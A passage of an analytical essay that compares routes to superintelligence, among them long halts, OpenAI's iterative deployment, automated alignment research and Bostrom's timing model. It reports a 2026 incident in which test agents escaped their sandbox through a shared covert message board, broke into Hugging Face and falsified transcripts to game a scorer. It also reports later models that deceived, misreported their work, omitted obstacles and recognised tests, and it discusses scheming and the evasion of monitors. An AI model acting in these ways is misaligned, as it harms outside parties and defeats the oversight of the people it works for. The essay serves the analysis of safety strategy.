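Over a wait that long, the yearly risk during the halt matters a lot. The table assumes that building superintelligence now carries a 30% risk and shows the highest risk the later attempt could carry if the halt is to be worthwhile.

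| Yearly risk during the halt | 20-year halt | 40-year halt | 60-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 1% | 14% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 30% figure. If the risk of building superintelligence now is 95%, a 40-year halt with a 1% risk each year is worthwhile as long as the later attempt's risk is below about 93%. Someone who agrees with them about the present danger can therefore accept a very long halt and only modest benefits from enhancement, while someone who thinks the risk is 30% needs the halt to be safe and the enhanced researchers to be much better at alignment.

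The yearly risk also has to include the chance that the ban collapses and a new race begins, possibly with much more powerful computers. Bostrom warned that hardware progress can make a takeoff faster, because developers who find the right methods can immediately run them on machines far better than the minimum required. Another participant in the 2026 discussion therefore argued that a long shutdown should also ban research on more efficient chips and reduce the capacity to make them. Without those limits, several more decades of hardware progress could leave the world in more danger after the halt than before it.

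## Iterative deployment: reaching AGI in small public steps

A halt of several decades would give people time to prepare but no experience of more capable systems. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wants that experience early. It builds AI in successive versions, releases them to the public and uses what it learns from their use to make the next ones safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI doesn't plan to stop at any particular level of capability, so this is a direct route in small steps.

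OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that gradual releases give people and governments time to see what the systems can do, adapt the economy and write regulations. They also reveal mistakes while little is at stake, so developers are less likely to have only one chance to get it right. Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or accelerating an unsafe race. He also expected progress to be fast in the final stages even if it started slowly, so the steps could be largest when mistakes matter most.

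OpenAI later tied the argument to a view of how AI progresses, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). If AGI will arrive in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. If AGI is one point in a continuous series, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it had taken the first approach in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2, and had since moved to the second. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes this history. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative development. If he is right, a company can release its systems in steps and still hold each one back until it has evidence that the step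 is safe.

By 2026 OpenAI was saying more about when to slow down. It argued in *Built for broad benefit* that the world should be able to slow the most advanced AI development when safety and society need time to catch up. After a serious security breach that July, it promised to pace its own models' capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. Such a pause resembles a waystation, except that nobody has decided in advance where on the route it will come.

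### The overhang argument

Altman also thought that AGI might be safer if it came soon. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a repost of his essay on the Alignment Forum, he wrote that many people at OpenAI favoured short timelines with a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would leave less unused computing power (a "compute overhang").

An AI system's capabilities depend on the methods its developers know and the computing power they can use. Chips get better and cheaper even when nobody is training larger models. If a ban or the lack of a crucial idea stops developers, the computing power available to them keeps growing while the amount they use stays the same. When the ban ends or the idea arrives, the first developer to act can use all of it at once. Capabilities then jump past intermediate systems that nobody has built or studied.

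Suppose affordable computing power doubles every year, and some dangerous behaviour first appears between 8 and 16 times today's scale. Developers who use the extra computing power as it becomes available will encounter this behaviour in their fourth year, after studying a system half the size. Developers who stop for five years and then use all the available computing power will go straight to 32 times today's scale, with only experience of today's systems to guide them.

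This assumes that chips would keep improving at the same rate during the halt. AI companies' orders pay for much of that improvement, so a long halt would probably slow it. The argument also supports building larger systems but not releasing them, since a company could use all its computing power and keep the results to itself. The case for public release has to depend on the other gap, between what developers have and what the rest of society has seen.

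Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks this gap is already large. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was a massive "product overhang", because people had barely begun to learn what existing models could do for them. He expected the benefits to keep growing throughout a ten-year halt to all training. Irving was arguing that people would lose less from a halt than they fear, but his point also counts against OpenAI's claim that gradual releases give society time to adapt, since each new model arrives long before people have adapted to the last one.

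### Releases bring money and rivals

One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy thought that releasing ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race between AI companies, shortened timelines and made coordination harder. The commenter argued that short timelines might help coordination while only a few companies are at the frontier, but only if those companies are seriously trying to coordinate. The commenter also suspected that Altman's argument rationalised what he already wanted to do.

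Public releases can speed up AI progress enough to cancel the benefit of learning from them. If AGI would take 12 years without public releases and 8 with them, people would have to learn 50% more each year to be equally well prepared. Releases may well teach people that much, because millions of users find problems that a company's own staff would miss. OpenAI's defenders can also argue that rivals would have discovered the same methods a little later, and that governments began to take AI seriously only after the public had used it. Nobody can observe how the last few years would have gone without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the faster progress or the added learning had the larger effect.

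Altman's promise to change course if the risks grew is a partial answer, but it leaves OpenAI to decide when they have grown. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the plan to an imagined promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI is also under commercial pressure to keep releasing models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released its latest flagship model days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public, and while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

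### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. It also left out the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

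Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in folder names on Artifactory, a server they could all download software from. More agents joined this message board, and some used flaws in the server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day.

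OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

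Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the intended flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

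One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join.

### Had earlier steps predicted it?

Almost every part of the attack had a precedent in the previous two months. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident.

| Part of the July attack | Earlier sign |
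|---|---|
| Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet | One tried and failed on 8 May, and others had succeeded by 26 May |
| Agents shared a message board | One left a note asking for a missing file on 12 May, and others found such notes the next day |
| Agents used Hugging Face login tokens that people had exposed online | Agents did this on 13 and 26 May |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems | Agents gained it on Artifactory on 26 June |

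People at OpenAI saw some of this at the time. In late May an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led security staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity made the server fail. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board. The leaders handling the failure hadn't understood that the agents were working together. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day.

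So the small steps did reveal much of what OpenAI needed to know. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The size of the attack would have been harder to foresee. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. Hundreds of agents divided up the work of the break-in, far more than a few notes in May about a missing file would have suggested.

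None of the signs in the table came from public use. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI's released models run behind safeguards that the test left out. When OpenAI later tested those safeguards, it found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Years of experience with released products could therefore have made people too confident about how the same models would behave in a laboratory. Iterative deployment can teach developers a lot about products, but some of the most dangerous uses of a model may come before its release.

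The steps also changed the behavior they were supposed to measure. During training, the model sometimes earned rewards by tampering with its surroundings or cheating, which made it more likely to do so again. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

Most of this record comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response.

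### From the break-in to GPT-6.2

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

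OpenAI built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the next flagship model in September, gives that model's rate as 0%. These first results are the company's own, but they suggest that it found a serious fault and greatly reduced it within two months.

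The improvement did not last. OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its permissions. It also wrote better and was less "lazy" about complex jobs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Training a model to persist at hard tasks may make it worse at stopping when it should.

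OpenAI can reasonably count this as a success for its approach, since its tests found the problem and it gave up a planned release. But GPT-6.1 Astra was only a small update to a model that had scored perfectly on a closely related test. If good behaviour can deteriorate over one update, then testing one model provides only weak evidence about how the next will behave.

OpenAI had also paused training in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds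 of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Like GPT-6 Astra, it reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before OpenAI expanded its own use of the model, it strengthened its sandboxes and built a central system that can stop the models' work.

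Yet GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles out of its reports on its work more often than GPT-6.1 Astra did, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The newer model's omissions may be milder, but honest reporting was one of the two areas where OpenAI had found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognising when someone is testing it. If models behave better when they recognise a test, developers will learn less from each step.

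### When systems surpass their overseers

Irving doubts that experience with weaker systems will carry over to superintelligence, which he thinks could arrive within two or three years. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all of today's evidence comes from before that shift. Smaller steps don't remove this problem, because at some point supervisors still lose the ability to tell good work from work that only looks good, and the usual signs of success become less reliable.

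He has seen training generalise badly. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team added poetry to its training, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The team could see the fault and correct it, which might not be possible with a misaligned superintelligence.

Many people at the AI companies are more optimistic. Irving recalls having the same disagreement in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who thought that a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well when developers scaled it up. Irving accepts that generalisation improves as models do, but thinks the companies rely on it too much. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The companies also hope to keep up by monitoring AI systems closely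 and using some to help supervise others. Irving thinks this combination could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. The agents found security flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about, so in one field they were already ahead of their overseers. They still described their actions in words that a monitor could have flagged, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. But they worked hard to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. Close monitoring may therefore keep working for some time after a model surpasses people in a field, provided its written reasoning remains honest.

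### Losing influence through acceptable steps

A series of releases could also go wrong without any system misbehaving. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement can look sensible because the AI is cheaper or better, and anyone who refuses may lose out to competitors who accept. Companies that no longer need workers might then use their wealth to influence governments that no longer need taxpayers.

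If each release reduced people's influence over major decisions by 5%, no single release would look alarming, but after 20 of them people would have lost almost two-thirds of their influence. Testing each model separately would not reveal this, because the harm comes from the combined effect of many releases.

Supporters of gradual release can answer that slow change gives people time to notice this problem. Voters could tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans, and well-aligned AI systems could warn people when they were losing control. People who owned shares in AI companies might also keep some economic power after their labour lost its value. These are good answers as long as people act while institutions still depend on them. If they wait until the loss is obvious, they may no longer have the strikes, taxes and votes that once made governments listen. Irving agrees that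 market forces alone wouldn't secure a good future for people once machines could both produce and consume everything. He would count preserving people's resources and political influence as part of aligning a superintelligence.

### How to tell whether a step is small enough

A step is small enough if developers can predict from the last system how the next one will fail, and can deal with the failure before going further. They could test this by publishing forecasts before training each model of what kinds of misbehaviour they expect and how often each will occur, with and without safeguards. If several models in a row stayed within the forecasts, that would be good evidence that the steps were small enough. A new kind of failure, or a familiar one on a much larger scale, would show that the step was too big. The step to the model behind the Hugging Face attack fails this test, since OpenAI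 restarted its evaluations on 7 July without anticipating what happened the next day.

Developers also have to respond to warnings faster than they build new systems. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the internal team's discovery in late May and the decision on 19 July to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. Development moved even faster inside the company, which began training several new research models in May and June alone.

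Answering Irving's objection requires forecasts in fields where models already outperform their supervisors but people can check the results later. Examples include finding security flaws, which a software maker can confirm, and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Accurate forecasts in these fields wouldn't prove that oversight will work on a general superintelligence, but repeated surprises would be a strong reason to stop.

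The test for gradual disempowerment is whether people can still reverse a step. A government could occasionally switch off the AI in one of its offices for a month and see whether the staff can do the work. If they can't, the office already depends on the AI, even if each release that led there seemed small.

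## Using weaker AI to make stronger AI safe

OpenAI's approach depends on people learning enough from each system to control the next one. People may learn too slowly once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Some developers therefore hope to use AI systems for safety research while those systems are still weak enough to manage. This is a staged route if the developers then keep AI at that level until the research has made the next step safe.

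### Keeping capability within the safe range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two levels of AI capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help it do so.

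Safety progress extends the range. For example, researchers might find better ways to shape an AI system's motives, or improve computer security so that a misbehaving system can do less harm. Risk evaluation uses tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts and scientific study of how AI works to find out where the frontier and the range are and where the next project would put them. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or stop development when the next system would fall outside the range. It can come from a company's own caution, an agreement between rivals or a law.

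Carlsmith compares developers to explorers in a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Safety progress is little use if developers can't see the risks or won't stop for them.

Each developer has its own frontier and range, so one company's caution doesn't protect anyone from a careless rival. A commenter on one of Carlsmith's later essays found "safety range" ambiguous, because a company that did everything right could safely deploy a more powerful system than a real company that makes ordinary mistakes. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications to keep the model simple. Planners should probably use the range of a real company, since OpenAI had most of the warnings it needed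 before the Hugging Face break-in and still failed to prevent it.

### What makes a good waystation

Carlsmith lists many possible waystations. Governments could agree on a global pause, or ban only certain kinds of AI, such as autonomous general-purpose agents. A coalition of countries that take safety seriously could become powerful enough to set the rules, or rival countries could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Scientists could learn to prove mathematically that a system is safe, understand its inner workings, or forecast its risks much more accurately. Developers could also aim for more capable researchers, either enhanced humans (including whole brain emulations) or AI systems that help with alignment, emulation or monitoring a pause.

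His test for a good waystation is whether it is clear why the path becomes much easier from there. A global pause fails this test by itself, so Yudkowsky and Soares combine it with enhancing human intelligence. AI systems that do alignment research pass if their work extends the safety range faster than other work advances the frontier.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research can help build more capable systems, which are better still at AI research. If only capability research gets this help, human safety researchers will soon fall behind. Carlsmith hopes to set up a second feedback loop, in which safe AI systems do work that makes it safe to build and use stronger ones.

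Suppose the safety range extends 4 units above the frontier, and each month the frontier rises by 1 unit and the top of the range by half a unit. The frontier will leave the range after eight months. If AI makes capability research four times faster and doesn't help with safety, this will happen in just over a month. If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, it will happen in two months, so even equal help leaves people less time than before. To keep up indefinitely with capability research that is four times faster, safety research would have to become eight times faster, or somebody would have to slow capability research down.

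Carlsmith thinks the best place to slow down may be a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but couldn't take over the world, given people's precautions. Before that point, a pause gives time mostly to human researchers. Beyond it, people would be working with systems that could disempower humanity and relying on them to choose not to. (The AI Futures Project's negotiated slowdown would keep AI at about the level of top human experts for a decade.)

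The sweet spot may be very narrow, and it may not exist if any system able to transform safety work could also take over. Waiting there is also more dangerous than waiting at an earlier stage of development, because the systems are close to being able to take over and could quickly produce more capable ones if someone told them to. Carlsmith acknowledges that people have good reason to distrust developers who race to the edge of disaster while promising to stop at the last moment.

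### The bootstrapping problem

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) sets a more exact target, AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", borrowing the term "minimum viable product" from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence should also be able to build this weaker system, so aiming for it first doesn't rule out success. It might also help humans succeed where they would fail alone, because many fast copies of such an AI could do a huge amount of work.

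This is a good argument that the staged route is feasible whenever the direct one is, but it doesn't establish that the staged route is safer, because a developer that reaches the waystation may not be able to stay there long enough to use it.

Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, object that people have to solve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI, so they can't rely on AI to solve it for them. Carlsmith answers that the first AIs that do alignment research don't have to meet the standard for a superintelligence, because people can restrict what these AIs do and check their results. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build such AIs with a lot more of the experimental research already under way. Similarly, developers might build an AI that does excellent physics without first doing much physics themselves.

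This answer works only if the AI systems do good research, people can tell that it's good, and the research is done before much stronger systems arrive.

### How good is the research so far?

Carlsmith expects AI to do best where people can judge research by whether a number improves, such as how often a model lies in a test. Most experimental science is harder to judge because somebody has to interpret the results, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. What he calls conceptual research is the hardest to judge, since people can only think and argue about whether a conclusion is right. This includes philosophy and much of the work of deciding which alignment problems matter and whether a whole safety plan makes sense.

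In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small AI models to reduce ten faults that people can measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards).

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and run it for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five tests of the fault and rejected any method that significantly damaged its general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

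A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of those shares. With two tests, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20% (the square root of 0.4 × 0.1). A method that made no progress on any one test would score zero overall, so agents couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the rest.

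For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the faults in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But they didn't eliminate the faults. When Chen and colleagues tested the full system against versions with parts removed, the full system closed 23% of the gap on sycophancy in one comparison and 29% in another.

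Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison wasn't fair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A more informative result is that 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which they chose their own direction. For this kind of problem, the agents seem to need people mainly to decide what to measure.

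In these experiments a strong AI improved much weaker ones, but a staged route needs weaker AI to improve stronger AI. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 brought that version's alignment score to 65% with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues report. The two models were also very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capabilities index, so the result is weak evidence about larger steps.

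AI did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

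The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to the authors', but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

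Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues have published one of the agents' papers so that other experts can judge it, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Until someone gets a better result, the evidence supports using AI to fix known faults but not to find faults that researchers have overlooked.

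### Research that looks right

The two rejected papers did no harm because everyone could see they were bad, but a wrong paper that passed review would be much more dangerous. Even the AI reviewers the agents consulted never recommended accepting the two papers, and they raised many of the problems the human reviewers found later.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, makes this the main objection to automated alignment research. The paper describes a chain in which copies of one AI system help people estimate the chance that the next system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the chance seems low enough, the developers deploy the next system, which then helps assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could end with developers deploying a dangerous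 system even if every AI researcher in the chain was honest.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find than a human researcher's. Developers train AI on people's approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. An AI can also make mistakes no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. AI systems may produce more research than anyone can review carefully, and some of it may eventually depend on arguments people can't follow.

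Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken theory through later experiments, as physicists did with the aether, an invisible substance they once believed light travelled through. The experiment that reveals the alignment researchers' mistake could be the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

A safety assessment can also be wrong when each study behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming. Researchers run ten tests, each of which always passes a safe system and has a 50% chance of catching a scheming one. If the tests are independent and the system passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a mistaken assumption that would let any scheming system pass, the chance that the system is scheming is still about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher, and ninety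 more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues give some reason to expect such shared mistakes. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, taken from the existing literature. Opus 4.8 also both did the research and checked it for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A copy of the same model might miss a subtler trick, or an honest error that it would have made itself.

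Carlsmith replies that people at the waystation would have to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's work. Experts already judge their colleagues' research, although they can usually assume that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. He also argues that companies have a commercial reason to solve much of the problem, because they need reliable ways to check AI's work in medicine, engineering and capability research. But a mistake in a safety assessment might be irreversible, whereas a company can repeat a failed training run.

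His most practical suggestion is to test checking methods on questions whose answers somebody already knows. For example, developers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with its help. They could also plant errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people spot them. AI systems could run a great many such experiments, which people can judge fairly well, and so improve the methods for checking conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments.

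They doubt that current methods are good enough. One method is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope it does equally well on tasks they can't, but nobody can directly measure whether it does. Another is to break a hard question into easier ones, perhaps by having two AI systems debate it so that people need to judge only the crucial points. Experts may still disagree about some of those points, and no existing method reliably combines answers that share the same sources of error. This problem matters most when people make the final decision about whether the next system is safe, because they must weigh all the evidence together. It matters little for a fault like sycophancy, which many different tests can measure.

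### Helpers without goals

A scheming AI could sabotage alignment research, or do it badly while working hard on capabilities. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research may not be schemers, and that if they are, developers might be able to detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, developers could use schemers only for work that humans can check thoroughly, but he finds this frightening and says they should look for a different plan first.

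In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. One use would be to help people build smarter AI more safely, a task the researchers consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. To keep the Scientist AI from becoming an agent, they suggest methods such as a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world.

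A system with no goals would have no motive for sabotage, which could remove much of the danger from an AI that understands more than its users. It could still make mistakes, and people would have to decide which of its answers to trust. Work might also be slower, because people using a Scientist AI would have to write code, run experiments and try again themselves, or hand those tasks to an agent. Chen and colleagues' agents did all this without waiting for anyone. Somebody could also connect a Scientist AI to software that acts on its answers, which would turn it into an agent. Bengio's proposal is therefore safest if governments or companies restrict agents, and restricting agents is itself one of Carlsmith's waystations.

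### Getting the research in time

Automated alignment research might work but come too late. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people try to automate both. Companies can ultimately measure capability by objective results such as revenue, and they can recover from a failure and try again. For alignment, they have to rely on human judgment, which may be wrong.

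Chen and colleagues see a similar danger in their own work. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train and score. Some more serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Alignment research could then slow down while capability research, where feedback is easier to get, does not.

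Money may be less of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. But Carlsmith worries that companies won't give safety enough computing power, staff or leaders' attention when the same AI systems could be improving their products. He therefore wants developers to slow down even if automated alignment research is going well. With thousands of capable AI systems doing safety research, an extra month could produce far more of it than a month does today.

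## Fast development followed by a short pause: Bostrom's timing model

If a month of safety research achieves more once AI can do much of the research, it may be better to reach that point quickly and pause there than to go slowly throughout. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when such a pause is worthwhile and how long it should last. He summarizes his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This is a staged route with one late waystation, which people leave when the benefit of further safety work no longer justifies the delay.

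Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

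(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Someone with a constant 1-in-40 risk of dying each year (m₀) can expect to live another 40 years, and someone with a 1-in-1,400 risk (m₁) can expect another 1,400. If superintelligence extended remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk from developing it would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

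The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years by 3% a year. For them, 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 years about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises to 72%.

The rule also averages life expectancy across people, which can hide who benefits. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got the longer lives. Suppose 1% of people could expect to live 1,400 more years and everyone else still had 40 years. The average would be 53.6 years, so the rule would allow a 25% risk of killing everyone, even though 99% of people would gain nothing by taking it.

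### How long to wait

Safety research may reduce the risk over time, so people also have to decide when to launch. While they wait, about 2.5% of those alive die each year from ordinary causes and never benefit. If the risk of launching falls at a steady rate r, life expectancy is highest when people launch as soon as the risk reaches

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (r ≈ 0.105), p* is about 19%. People who start with a 20% risk should wait eight months, and people who start with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years, so that both launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

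The longest waits come when progress is slow but not negligible. With a starting risk of 80%, the best wait is 1.9 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, 4.6 years if it removes 50%, and about 14 years if it removes 10% or 1%. At 0.1%, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is better. (The published table also gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, but a commenter who repeated the calculation found that this should be 31.4.)

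The next table keeps progress at 10% a year and varies what people care about. The last row adds diminishing returns, meaning people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, which suggests they value extra years this way.

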